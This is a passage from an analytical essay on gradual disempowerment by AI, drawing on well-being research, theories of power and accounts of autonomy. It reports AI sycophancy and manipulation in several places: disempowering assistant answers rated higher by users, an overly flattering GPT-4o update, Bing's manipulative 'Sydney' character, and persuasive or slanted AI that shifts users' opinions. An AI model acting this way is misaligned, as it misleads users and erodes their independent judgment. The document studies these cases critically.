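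People may also find it harder to get used to losing influence than to losing money. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work on the same German panel, which found that people adapted completely to changes in income within four years but not at all to changes in the prestige of their occupation. Prestige often goes together with influence, but it isn't the same thing.

### A changed feeling or a changed scale

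When scores do recover, people may not feel any better. Suppose a resident rates her life at 8 before the council loses its powers, 6 just afterwards and 8 again ten years later. She may have recovered, or she may feel the same as when she answered 6 but now call that feeling an 8 because she has heard about towns where things are worse. Clark and colleagues point out that such a change in how people use the scale would look like adaptation in the data.

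Researchers can ask her to rate her old life again on the scale she uses now. If she has really recovered, she should still give it 8, but if her scale has shifted by two points, she should give it 10. This test relies on her memory, which may also have drifted. A safer check is to have her rate the same description of an imaginary person's life each time she rates her own, and see whether her rating of the imaginary life goes up.

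Some adaptation seems real. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people and asked about their mood at random moments for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, although healthy people expected dialysis to make them much more miserable. Momentary reports depend less on memory or on an overall judgment of one's life, but they still use a scale, and the researchers had no reports from before the patients fell ill.

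Whether residents really feel fine or have only changed how they use the scale matters less for detecting lost influence than it does in medicine. If they have only changed how they use the scale, their scores hide unhappiness, but even scores that accurately reflect their feelings don't measure who decides the budget.

### Does lost control show up in surveys?

Satisfaction and well-being scores often fall when people lose influence, at least when they lose control over their own daily lives. *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Kohler and Vanhoutte, 2025) followed more than 3,500 Europeans who began to have trouble with everyday activities such as washing and dressing. Their scores fell substantially on three measures, one of which includes questions about control and autonomy.

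The best-known experiment, reported by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin in 1976, involved 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. The administrator told those on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives, and let them choose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. He told those on the other floor that the staff would take care of them, and nurses watered their plants. Three weeks later, 48 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second said they had become happier. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how much control they said they felt, and over a fifth of the residents said they didn't understand what the researchers meant by control.

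The evidence from this famous experiment is weaker than its reputation. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors rather than individuals, so any other difference between the two floors or their nurses could explain the result. Eighteen months later, 15 per cent of the group with more responsibility had died, compared with 30 per cent of the other group. After Rodin and Langer corrected a statistical error, this difference fell short of the usual standard of significance.

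In a small study by Richard Schulz, elderly residents who could choose or predict when students visited them did better at first but declined after the visits ended. Residents without that control stayed about the same. Having control and then losing it may be worse than never having had it.

Political influence may matter to happiness too. In a 2000 study, Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer compared about 6,000 people across the Swiss cantons, which differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on laws and spending. Each extra point on a six-point index of these rights went with a rise of nearly 3 percentage points in the share of people who reported very high life satisfaction. Foreigners, who live under the same policies but can't vote on them, benefited less. This suggests that people valued taking part as well as getting better policies. But in 2008, David Dorn and colleagues found no robust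 link in newer Swiss data once they allowed for cultural differences such as language. French-speaking cantons tend to have weaker direct democracy, and their people may be less satisfied for other reasons.

Across countries, the link with *felt* control is much stronger. In 2009 Paolo Verme analysed more than 260,000 answers from 84 countries to a question about how much free choice and control people feel they have over their lives. The answers predicted life satisfaction better than income, health or marriage did. Cheerful people may feel freer, which would produce the same pattern. The question is also about a person's own life, so a resident thinking of her job and marriage could truthfully answer 9 out of 10 while having no say in how her town is run.

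Even if losing a say in decisions makes people less happy, other changes can hide the effect. Suppose losing her say lowers a resident's satisfaction by 0.3 points, while seeing a doctor sooner raises it by 0.5. She may be better off overall, but nobody could tell from the net rise of 0.2 that she had lost any influence.

### Feeling in control without being in control

Surveys could ask directly whether people can change what happens to them, but people judge this partly by whether things turn out as they want. In a 1979 experiment, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose whether to press a button and then estimate how much control they had over a green light. When the light came on often, students who weren't depressed thought they had a fair amount of control even if they had none. Later researchers have questioned Alloy and Abramson's more famous claim, that depressed people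 judge their control more accurately, but many have confirmed that people overestimate their control when the result they want is common.

With a capable AI, people would very often get the results they want. Suppose a resident asks her AI-run town for ten changes in a year and gets eight. She will probably think the town listens to her. But if the AI had already planned those eight changes, her requests made no difference to them. Her sense of control would be strongest where the AI was best at predicting what she wanted, and she would discover her lack of influence only when she wanted something the AI was not going to do.

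### Approval ratings and 1.5 million conversations

Companies that build AI assistants can measure satisfaction by collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, then use those ratings to train the next model to produce more of what people like. If people like behavior that reduces their own influence, this training could make assistants do more of it.

The fullest evidence comes from a study by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment. It covers 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025, and its lead author worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An AI classifier screened the conversations for potential harm to users' beliefs, value judgments and actions. For example, the assistant might agree with a user that strangers are plotting against him, judge whether someone's partner is a bad person, or write the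 message that ends a relationship.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the severe kinds. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so these figures are best treated as rough estimates.

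In the separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, all three kinds of potential harm were associated with higher approval. In the few cases where harm seems to have actually happened, users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still approved more often than average. Those who had acted against their own values approved much less often, partly because the classifier identified many of these cases by the regret users expressed, sometimes immediately after sending a message that the AI had drafted. Approval ratings can't reveal mistakes that users haven't noticed.

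Conversations with potential for harm also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't settle on a cause. The rate also rose within riskier topics, so a shift toward those topics doesn't fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in an AI. Or, as the models made fewer simple errors, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated data.

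### Bad ratings or a real wish to defer

The high ratings could be misleading, or they could reflect a lasting wish to defer. Experiments on sycophantic AI, which flatters people or agrees with them too readily, support the first explanation. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a less agreeable assistant. People who used the sycophantic assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They valued an assistant that made them feel right, which isn't the same as wanting somebody else to decide.

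Developers have already run into this problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it was too flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. The effect isn't inevitable. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering answers, then used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt. Although users seem to like disempowering answers, picking this way made such answers neither much more nor much less common.

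There is also some evidence that users want to defer. In the conversations about values, they nearly always asked outright for a verdict and rarely pushed back on the answer. Many people also ask priests, doctors and older sisters what to do, and would be annoyed if they got only a question back. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring isn't harmful in itself.

Asking users at different times would help separate the explanations. A company could ask them in advance, on an ordinary day, whether they want an assistant that gives verdicts or one that helps them think, and ask again a month after the advice, when they know how it turned out. If people choose the verdicts beforehand and are still glad afterwards, they probably want to defer. If they approve only in the moment, their rating is a poor training signal. This method would work better for advice about jobs than for advice about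 conspiracy theories, because people who never discover that the advice was wrong would still be glad they got it.

Replacing thumbs-up ratings with long-term well-being scores wouldn't solve the whole problem, because an assistant trained to raise those scores could succeed by lowering people's expectations. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues for AI that promotes human flourishing, but warns against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. It proposes letting people choose the goals that a system pursues for them, including the option of a system that simply follows instructions.

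### Testing influence directly

A better measure of influence would test whether people can change a decision, regardless of how influential they feel. A town could collect 200 requests from residents to change an AI's decisions, pass on 100 chosen at random and hold back the rest for three months. Suppose that in those three months the AI makes 80 of the changes in the requests it received and 76 of the changes in the requests held back. Residents whose requests were passed on would see an 80 per cent success rate and might feel very influential, but passing on the requests raised the rate by only 4 percentage points.

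The test would need to include some requests that go against what the AI would otherwise do, since people need influence most when they disagree with the AI. It would also need to cover important matters, because residents who could always move a bench but never change the budget might score well on a simple count of requests granted. A low score could also mean the requests were foolish, so someone other than the AI would have to judge whether it had good reasons for refusing.

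A similar test would work for someone who uses an AI assistant. A researcher could ask her opinion on a planning dispute, wait a week, and then have the assistant draft her a letter with one paragraph that argues the opposite side. If she notices and changes the paragraph, she still controls what goes out under her name. If she signs the letter unchanged and rates it highly, her rating shows only that she was pleased with it.

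Satisfaction surveys would still be worth running alongside such tests because they can show that people are miserable, which a count of altered decisions would miss. Residents of a town could have plenty of influence and still hate their lives.

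## Power exercised by shaping what people want

People often benefit from what others want or don't want, and they may have helped to shape those wants. A landowner has an easier life if his tenants don't want the land, and a company that supplies a town's AI earns more if residents don't want to decide things themselves. Elster's fox is a different case, because nobody gained when it stopped wanting the grapes.

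### Three dimensions of power

The sociologist Steven Lukes distinguishes three dimensions of power in *Power* (1974; second edition 2005). The most visible is winning an open disagreement. In the 1950s the political scientist Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven by checking whose preferences prevailed on urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. Different groups won on different issues, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city.

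People can also use power to keep an issue from reaching a decision. In Baltimore, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz found that the mayor and business leaders had deflected black residents' demands by making a few appointments and setting up task forces. The residents knew what they wanted, but anyone who counted only votes and decisions would have missed this use of power.

The third dimension of power works by shaping what people want or believe, so that they never form a grievance. They may see no alternative to their position, or think it natural or ordained by God. Lukes's example is the Indian caste system. Low castes that grew richer often took up Brahmin customs to raise their status, although the rules forbade it, which suggests that they did not accept the system as sincerely as outsiders often thought. Lukes grants that climbing a hierarchy is also a way of accepting it. He finds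 it more telling that large numbers of Untouchables, the people at the bottom, converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which offered some hope of escape from caste.

Lukes holds that power is most effective when it is hardest to observe, which leaves him open to the objection that the power he describes may not exist. Nelson Polsby objected that outsiders have no right to decide what residents should have wanted. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people fail to act as a theory predicts, nobody can tell whether power stopped them or the theory was wrong.

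### What people would have wanted otherwise

Lukes replies that anyone who claims hidden power is at work must give reason to believe that people would have thought or acted differently without it, and must show how it prevented them from doing so.

His best example comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a clean-air law in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and still dominated, did not pass one until 1962. The company hardly had to do anything, as its executives agreed that pollution was terrible but took no position. One campaigner later wished there had been a fight. Crenson also compared interviews with leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended to get less attention where industry had a reputation for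 power.

East Chicago shows roughly what people in Gary might have done without a dominant employer. But the case is unusually easy to judge, because hardly anyone wants to breathe soot. Lukes has to assume that cleaner air wouldn't have led to job losses, which people in a one-company town might well have doubted. They may also have wanted clean air but seen no point in asking for it, in which case US Steel controlled the agenda without changing what anyone wanted. Lukes himself places the study on the border between controlling the agenda and shaping what people want.

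The invented town would need a similar comparison, perhaps with a neighbouring town that has equally good services but no supplier whose income depends on delegation. If people in the neighbouring town still wanted a say in the budget, the contentment of people in the AI-run town would look less like a free choice.

### A quiet valley in Appalachia

John Gaventa, whom Lukes supervised at Oxford, applied these ideas to the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. In *Power and Powerlessness*, Gaventa (1982) asks why people there mostly put up with extreme inequality. A British company had controlled the valley's rich coal and land for decades on behalf of absentee owners, while many residents were poor, out of work, malnourished or ill with black lung. Residents had protested at times, but union struggles were often violent, and in 1969 hired killers murdered the union reformer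 Jock Yablonski.

In Gaventa's explanation, the owners first won decisions about the valley's resources, then used their position to keep other issues off the agenda. Over time people came to feel powerless, and some accepted or even defended the arrangement. This makes the three dimensions look like stages. In the invented town, councillors might lose a few votes to the AI's supporters, then stop proposing alternatives, and eventually stop thinking of any.

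Some people in Appalachia who had stayed quiet later spoke up. Looking back in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) describes two large community organisations that grew out of research into who owned the land. Their members fought destructive mining and unequal taxes. Many people organised once they had seen the records, which is good evidence that they would have objected earlier if they could have. It is weaker evidence that anyone had shaped what they wanted, since they may simply not have known the facts.

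Most of the mining jobs have since disappeared, partly because strip mining needs few workers, so the miners have largely lost the ability to threaten a strike. Gaventa and Schwartzman found in *Power and Just Transitions* that new forms of power appeared as coal declined, while old ones remained.

### Consent as a performance

The political scientist James Scott thought that scholars often mistake feigned deference for agreement. His 1990 book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* draws on the examples of slaves, serfs, Untouchables and prisoners, who flattered the powerful in public and mocked them in private. It opens with an Ethiopian proverb in which a great lord passes and "the wise peasant bows deeply and silently farts." People in this position also resist by working slowly, pretending not to understand or only seeming to comply.

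Scott rejects the idea that people such as slaves and peasants usually think their position is just, and even the weaker idea that they think it is inevitable. They rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful.

Lukes answers that this evidence comes mostly from places with open coercion, where people have the strongest reasons to pretend. It doesn't show that milder power leaves people's wants unchanged, and people who pretend to accept their position for long enough may come to accept it. Scott himself allows two exceptions. People may come to accept their subordination if they can hope to rise, or if they have nowhere to talk freely among themselves.

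Gaventa now thinks that researchers who ask why people are quiet may overlook resistance, and that those who look for resistance may exaggerate small acts of it. In 2016 about 80 per cent of voters in the valley's four counties chose Donald Trump, while local groups went on challenging the mining companies. Someone who looked only at the election results would have missed these groups.

Scott's objection matters most for AI users who have something to lose by criticising it. Suppose a firm makes its accountants use AI, and 90 per cent of them say in a staff survey that they like it. Some may be protecting their jobs while quietly rewriting every draft. A researcher could learn more by comparing the AI's drafts with the letters clients receive. Someone who uses a chatbot at home has little reason to give it an insincere thumbs-up, so her rating probably reflects how she felt.

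His exception about private talk is more worrying. If residents take their complaints to the AI that runs the town, they may spend less time complaining to one another, which is how people often discover that they share a grievance. Those conversations could become rare without anyone forbidding them. This is speculation, but the absence of private dissent could also be a result of the arrangement.

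### Content and still dominated

Isaiah Berlin saw a related problem with defining freedom as not being stopped from doing what you want. Under that definition, a prisoner who no longer wants to leave his cell is free, and a tyrant who trains his subjects to give up their wishes has liberated them. Berlin came close to this definition in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* but later rejected it. He concluded that freedom depends on which doors are open, whether or not anyone wants to walk through them. A resident in year 40 who doesn't care about voting on the budget is no freer to vote on it than one who cares a great deal.

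Philip Pettit argued in 2011 that Berlin should have gone further. A woman might have every door open to her only because she stays on the good side of a doorkeeper who can shut any of them whenever he likes. Pettit thinks that if she can't become free by giving up her wish to use a closed door, she can't become free by charming the doorkeeper either. For her to be free, her options have to stay open whatever he wants.

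Pettit defines domination as being subject to someone else's power to interfere when you don't control that power. The classic example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere and the slave may be content, but the slave still depends on the master's goodwill.

On this view, the town's residents could be dominated even if the AI had never refused them anything, because its supplier, however generous, might be able to change its instructions at any time. The AI's obedience wouldn't protect the residents if it obeyed the supplier. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a 2023 article by Maas that similarly describes unaccountable power over machine learning as domination.

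Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom, and everyone depends on somebody's goodwill. Pettit can respond that a patient depends on her surgeon without being dominated, because the surgeon is accountable to courts and a medical board. The two views may agree in practice about the town, since residents can hardly estimate what a supplier will do decades later under different owners. Neither view implies that contented residents have bad lives, since they could be unfree and still well off on balance.

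### How AI could change what people want

AI could shift wants in at least three ways, which differ in what drives the change and in who gains from it.

| | A company steers its users | A system trains on approval | Culture changes by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What rises** | Sales or subscriptions | Ratings of the AI's answers | The reach of ideas and habits that spread easily |
| **The signal** | Purchases and time spent | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | How often people and machines repeat something |
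| **How wants shift** | The AI praises whatever the company sells | Users get more of what they approve of and grow used to it | People grow up with whatever has spread |
| **Who benefits** | The company | The company, and perhaps the users | Possibly nobody |

Deliberate steering is the simplest case. If the supplier told its AI to mention how tiring council meetings are whenever a resident asked about the budget, the supplier would be exercising power in Lukes's third dimension. Companies had incentives to steer people long before chatbots. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) describe how platforms designed recommendation systems to increase clicks, purchases and time spent. They warn that the resulting behaviour can change users' preferences, which then produce more of the same behaviour. That worry was hard to confirm. During the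 2020 American election, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely changed.

Training an AI on users' approval could change what people want without anyone intending it. Suppose half the town's users want verdicts from the AI and half want it to set out the arguments. One version gives each user what they want. It is approved of by 90 per cent of those who want verdicts and 70 per cent of those who want arguments, since arguments take effort to read, so overall approval is 80 per cent. Another version gives everyone verdicts. At first only half of those who want arguments approve of it, and its overall approval is 70 per cent. But if four-fifths of them come to want verdicts within a year, its approval rises to 86 per cent, higher than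 that of the version that gave all users what they originally wanted.

A company that compared the two versions for a week would keep the one that offers arguments, but after a year it would choose the one that had changed what its users wanted. It might honestly believe it had discovered what they liked.

Cultural selection can shape what people want without any company choosing to. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and practices as competing to be repeated. Ideas that badly harmed the people who held them used to die out with those people, but AI systems could keep such ideas going, and could favour ideas that are easy for machines to pass on. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could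 then make models from other companies adopt the same character. Sydney did little harm and probably didn't change what anyone wanted, but it spread widely without anyone planning it.

### Whether it is power if nobody is responsible

For Lukes, people exercise power only if they could have acted differently and could have known what they were doing. He thinks a drug company that fails to check whether its product is dangerous exercises power over its customers. Cigarette companies did not exercise that kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

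By this standard, training on approval can become an exercise of power even if the training stays the same. A company that couldn't have known that its system was shifting people's wants would be like the early cigarette makers. After studies such as the one by Sharma and colleagues, which linked disempowering conversations to higher ratings, companies can't easily claim ignorance of the risk, and they can find out whether it applies to their own users.

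Cultural selection is harder to classify. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2012), the political scientist Clarissa Hayward debates a similar case with Lukes. As factories and white families left older American cities, poor and black residents struggled to find decent housing. Some landlords discriminated, but much of the harm came from many people pursuing their own interests. Hayward still calls this power, because people created the constraints and could change them. Lukes calls it structure, except where particular people could have made a difference.

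Lukes worries that powerful people will blame the system for their own choices. After Hurricane Katrina, federal officials cited constitutional limits on sending troops to New Orleans, while a sheriff in Michigan sent help despite his governor's plea to wait. An AI company might likewise say that competition forces it to train its models on people's approval, but a rival that managed without such training would undermine that excuse.

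They disagree less than it first appears. Both accept that people can share political responsibility for fixing a problem even if none of them is to blame for it. Lukes also considers people powerful to the extent that they could help fix a problem, even if they did nothing to cause it. A government that could slow a harmful cultural change and chose not to would therefore be exercising power, although the change itself would not be an exercise of power.

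Lukes's narrower use of "power" seems better because it keeps attention on who could act. People lose just as much influence when cultural selection is called "structure" instead. Cultural selection does expose a limit in his test, though. Researchers can compare users of a steered assistant with users of a neutral one, but nobody can say what people would want without any culture. At most, researchers could compare one culture with another.

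### What experiments on AI persuasion measure

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far AI can change people's opinions by having nearly 77,000 British adults talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group, and by about 26 points among those who had started out opposed. A month after conversations with less specialised set-ups, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of factual claims, and the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate.

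Effects on real political choices were smaller in the United States. In an experiment before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points.

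Writing with an AI can also change people's opinions. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 2,582 people to write about subjects such as the death penalty. Some were given an AI that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences, and their views moved towards the AI's position by up to about half a point on a five-point scale. Most didn't notice the slant, and warning them about it made no difference. The researchers measured views soon after the writing, so how long the effect lasted is unknown.

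Some of this influence may not be power. Lukes is torn over whether rational persuasion counts as power, because the persuader causes someone to change her mind but she accepts the reasons for herself. The defence that she accepted the reasons herself is weaker when those reasons are false, and it hardly applies to a writer who never realised that anyone was trying to persuade her.

People can change their opinions without changing what they want or value. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide what people want into momentary urges, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and values. A resident might become convinced that the AI writes better budgets than the council and still want a vote, if only as a safeguard. Her want would have changed if she no longer cared about having a vote, and her values would have changed if she no longer thought self-government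 mattered for anyone. Most of the persuasion experiments measured only something like a change of opinion. Support for a candidate is closer to a want, but a shift of a few points over a few weeks is still little evidence of a change in what people value.

Small changes of opinion could add up if people act on them. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Few people would give up their religion or their children's school this way, but many have only a weak preference about who draws up the town's budget, and that preference could shift.

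## When a preference formed under AI influence is a person's own

If an AI shifts someone's weak preference about the town's budget, she may still hold the new preference sincerely. Whether it is hers in any deeper sense is a question about autonomy, which means living by desires and values that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into authenticity and competence, which includes being able to reason and control oneself. Philosophers disagree mostly about authenticity.

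Three residents of the invented town serve as test cases. In year 40, all three want the AI to keep deciding the budget, and they say they are glad to have this preference.

A librarian wanted the council to get its powers back. She asked an AI for the best arguments on both sides, checked its figures against the town's accounts, and changed her mind over several months.

A baker reads the news on an app designed to keep him there as long as possible. Clips of councillors shouting at one another hold his attention, so the app shows him more, and after two years he is sick of local democracy, though nobody intended this.

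AI has chosen a 20-year-old student's meals, friends and school subjects since she was born, and she has never wanted to decide much for herself.

### Endorsing a desire

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, so when he takes the drug he acts against his own will. A willing addict is happy to have the craving and makes it his own. Frankfurt called someone with no view about which of his desires he should act on a "wanton".

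The librarian, the baker and the student all pass Frankfurt's test if they wholeheartedly endorse their preferences. The student fails if she has never taken a view on her wish to defer, which would make her a wanton about it. Frankfurt accepted the result for people like the baker. Writing about moral responsibility, he said that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*).

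Gerald Dworkin also based autonomy on reflection, but added that manipulation or deception must not have distorted that reflection. The librarian still meets this standard, but the baker may not, because the clips gave him a lopsided picture of what councils do.

Endorsement may be the wrong thing to look for. A man who gives money away on impulse may think himself foolish, yet the generosity is still his. The theory also leads to a regress. If a desire becomes mine because I endorse it through a higher desire, something has to make the higher desire mine too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the regress by committing herself decisively, and later that she need only be satisfied, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance. Satisfaction is a poor safeguard against AI influence, because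 an influence that worked completely would leave no restlessness. The baker may feel less restlessness than the librarian, who still remembers some good arguments for the council.

### Asking where the desire came from

Alfred Mele's best-known case, from 1995, involves two philosophers. Ann works very long hours because she has come to believe, over many years, that the work matters. Beth is as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Ann's values to Beth overnight. The next morning, both women want to work all day and endorse that desire. Mele argues that Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's is not, although their present values are the same.

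Some philosophers accept that history can make no such difference, at least to blame. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) discusses a version in which Beth acquires the values of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, others can reasonably blame her, because her ill will is real wherever it came from. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle the town's problem, because the baker can be answerable for his vote even if it is weak support for the arrangement that shaped it.

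Mele now states one set of conditions under which a person is not responsible for an action:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly and radically changed them.
4. As a result, either only the implanted values could lead her to act otherwise, or she cannot bring herself to act otherwise at all.

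Nobody in the town meets these conditions. The baker's views changed slowly and not very radically, and the student had no earlier values to replace. Mele doesn't claim that everyone who fails to meet the conditions is responsible, so they don't show that the baker is. The conditions suit overnight change much better than gradual change.

John Christman's historical test is easier to apply to slow change. Its later form requires that a person would not feel alienated from a desire if she reflected, without distortion, on how she came to have it. The librarian could read a full record of her conversations without embarrassment. The baker's record would show that the app chose the shouting matches because they added four minutes to each visit. His preference counts as his own if he doesn't mind this, but not if he feels used and his disgust with the council starts to fade.

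Two bakers with the same history could therefore get different verdicts on whether their preferences are their own. That is defensible, since people differ in what they can accept about their pasts, but it favours easygoing people. The student has always known how she grew up and doesn't mind, so she passes too, unless her upbringing left her unable to question it.

### Contents and positions that rule autonomy out

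Natalie Stoljar argued in 2000 that the content of some preferences makes them not autonomous. She discussed women in a Californian study who had risked unwanted pregnancies, some of them because they believed that respectable women don't plan to have sex. The women had weighed costs and benefits, so tests based on reflection would tend to count them as autonomous. Stoljar thought they were not, because their choices rested on an oppressive norm about women.

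On this view, the reason for a preference matters a lot. The librarian thinks this particular AI draws up better budgets than the council did, but if the student thinks people like her aren't fit to decide anything, her preference rests on a demeaning belief. Paul Benson would reach a similar result by asking whether she trusts her own judgment enough to answer for her decisions.

In Marina Oshana's relational theory, autonomy depends on a person's social position. Someone who willingly becomes a slave is not autonomous, however carefully she chose it, because other people now control her life. The student clearly fails this test. The librarian and the baker are harder to classify, since they run their own lives but can't in practice take back control of the town.

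| Theory | Test | Librarian | Baker | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Wholehearted endorsement | Passes | Passes | Passes, if she has a view |
| Dworkin | Endorsement without manipulation | Passes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Christman | No alienation on learning the history | Passes | Depends on his reaction | Passes, if she can question her upbringing |
| Mele | No history that bypassed her judgment | Passes | Partly fails | Unclear |
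| Stoljar | No oppressive norm behind the preference | Passes | Depends on what he thinks of voters | Fails, if she thinks herself unfit to decide |
| Oshana | A position that leaves her in control | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fails |

Stoljar's and Oshana's theories best explain why the student's case is troubling, but they have a drawback. Nuns and soldiers choose lives of obedience, and a theory that denies them autonomy seems to reserve the word for lives the theorist approves of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that autonomy is supposed to protect people from interference, so any account of its basic form should count most adults as autonomous.

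Oshana's test also can't support an independent argument against gradual disempowerment. It would be circular to say that residents' contentment doesn't count because they lack control, and that their lack of control is bad because their contentment doesn't count. It seems clearer to treat a person's position as a question about her freedom, as Berlin and Pettit do, and to use "autonomy" for how her wants relate to her.

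### Which histories disqualify a preference

Everyone's values have causes they did not choose, such as parents, schools and a native language. Some philosophers conclude that people do not govern themselves if causes beyond their control determine what they do. On that view, the librarian is no more self-governing than the baker, so it can't help distinguish their cases.

Historical theorists therefore have to say which causes disqualify a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) warns that it is very hard to do this without assuming what the theory is meant to explain. It would be circular, for example, to say that brainwashing undermines autonomy because brainwashed people don't govern themselves.

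Mele and others answer that the bad influences bypass a person's capacity to assess her values and decide whether to keep them. The librarian could assess the arguments that persuaded her, while Beth's brainwashers bypassed her judgment. The baker's case is somewhere in between, because he watched real events and drew his own conclusions, but the app selected those events by what held his attention.

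Bypassing alone can't settle whether a preference is a person's own. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* acknowledges that many ordinary influences may involve bypassing, and that theorists who object to it don't hold that it always removes responsibility. Someone who grows fond of a song because a shop keeps playing it hasn't been seriously wronged. The importance of the value, and whether the person can still get rid of it, must also matter.

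Defenders of nudging, which steers people by changing how choices are presented without removing any options, make a similar point about everyday influence. They say nudges are inevitable because every choice is presented in some way. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that people could equally call the layout of an old, unplanned city "urban planning", but would gain nothing by it. This reply separates designed influences from accidental ones, but the influence on the baker fits neither description well. His app's designers meant to hold his attention but did not plan any effect on his politics.

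The student's history is harder to judge because everyone is shaped by somebody while growing up. Mele imagines a woman called Athena who comes into existence as an adult with a full set of values. She chose none of them, but she can drop any at will, and Mele thinks she could hold them autonomously. This suggests that the student's starting values can be her own even if she didn't choose them, as long as she is able to give them up.

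A child of strict religious parents usually meets neighbours who live differently. If the same AI raised every child in a town, a child there would have nobody raised differently to compare herself with, and she may have had no practice at making decisions. But an AI that let her make more decisions each year could do better than many parents. Whether the upbringing taught her to judge and revise her values matters more than whether a machine provided it.

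But that can't explain what went wrong for Beth, who may be just as able to reconsider her values as Ann is. The brainwashers destroyed her existing values without her consent. A historical theory therefore needs at least two grounds for disqualifying a preference: that someone's values were erased without her consent, or that she was left unable to revise the values she has. The baker has suffered a little of each, so it makes sense to call his preference partly his own.

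### When AI guides the reflection

Suppose the student asks an AI to help her think about her upbringing. It asks good questions, she answers honestly, and she concludes that she is content. Her conclusion would normally be evidence, by Frankfurt's, Dworkin's or Christman's test, that her preference is her own. But an AI also helped to produce the preference, and the AI's guidance may have produced her endorsement of it too. The wife in Friedman's example, who had been taught to value obedience, faced the same problem without any AI. Reflecting again won't help if the same AI guides that reflection.

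Koralus proposes that AI should support Socratic inquiry rather than steer people towards set answers. This would leave more of the judgment to the student, but the AI's choice of questions can still steer her. For example, the open questions "How would you feel about spending your evenings on a budget committee?" and "Who would notice if the AI got the budget wrong?" lead in opposite directions.

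The town could measure how much the choice of AI system affects residents' answers by randomly assigning 200 of them to reflect with one of two systems from different suppliers. Suppose 85 of the 100 residents in one group endorse delegation afterwards, and 40 of the 100 in the other. Leaving aside chance differences between the groups, at least 45 per cent of residents would give a different answer with the other system. Their endorsement would be poor evidence of what they think for themselves.

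If both groups gave the same answer, which system guided them would probably matter little, though the systems might share a bias, or the residents' upbringing might already have determined their answer. A third group that reflected only with other people would be a useful comparison. Nobody can reflect free of every influence, but people who have more than one influence can check them against each other.

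### Separating legitimate from illegitimate change

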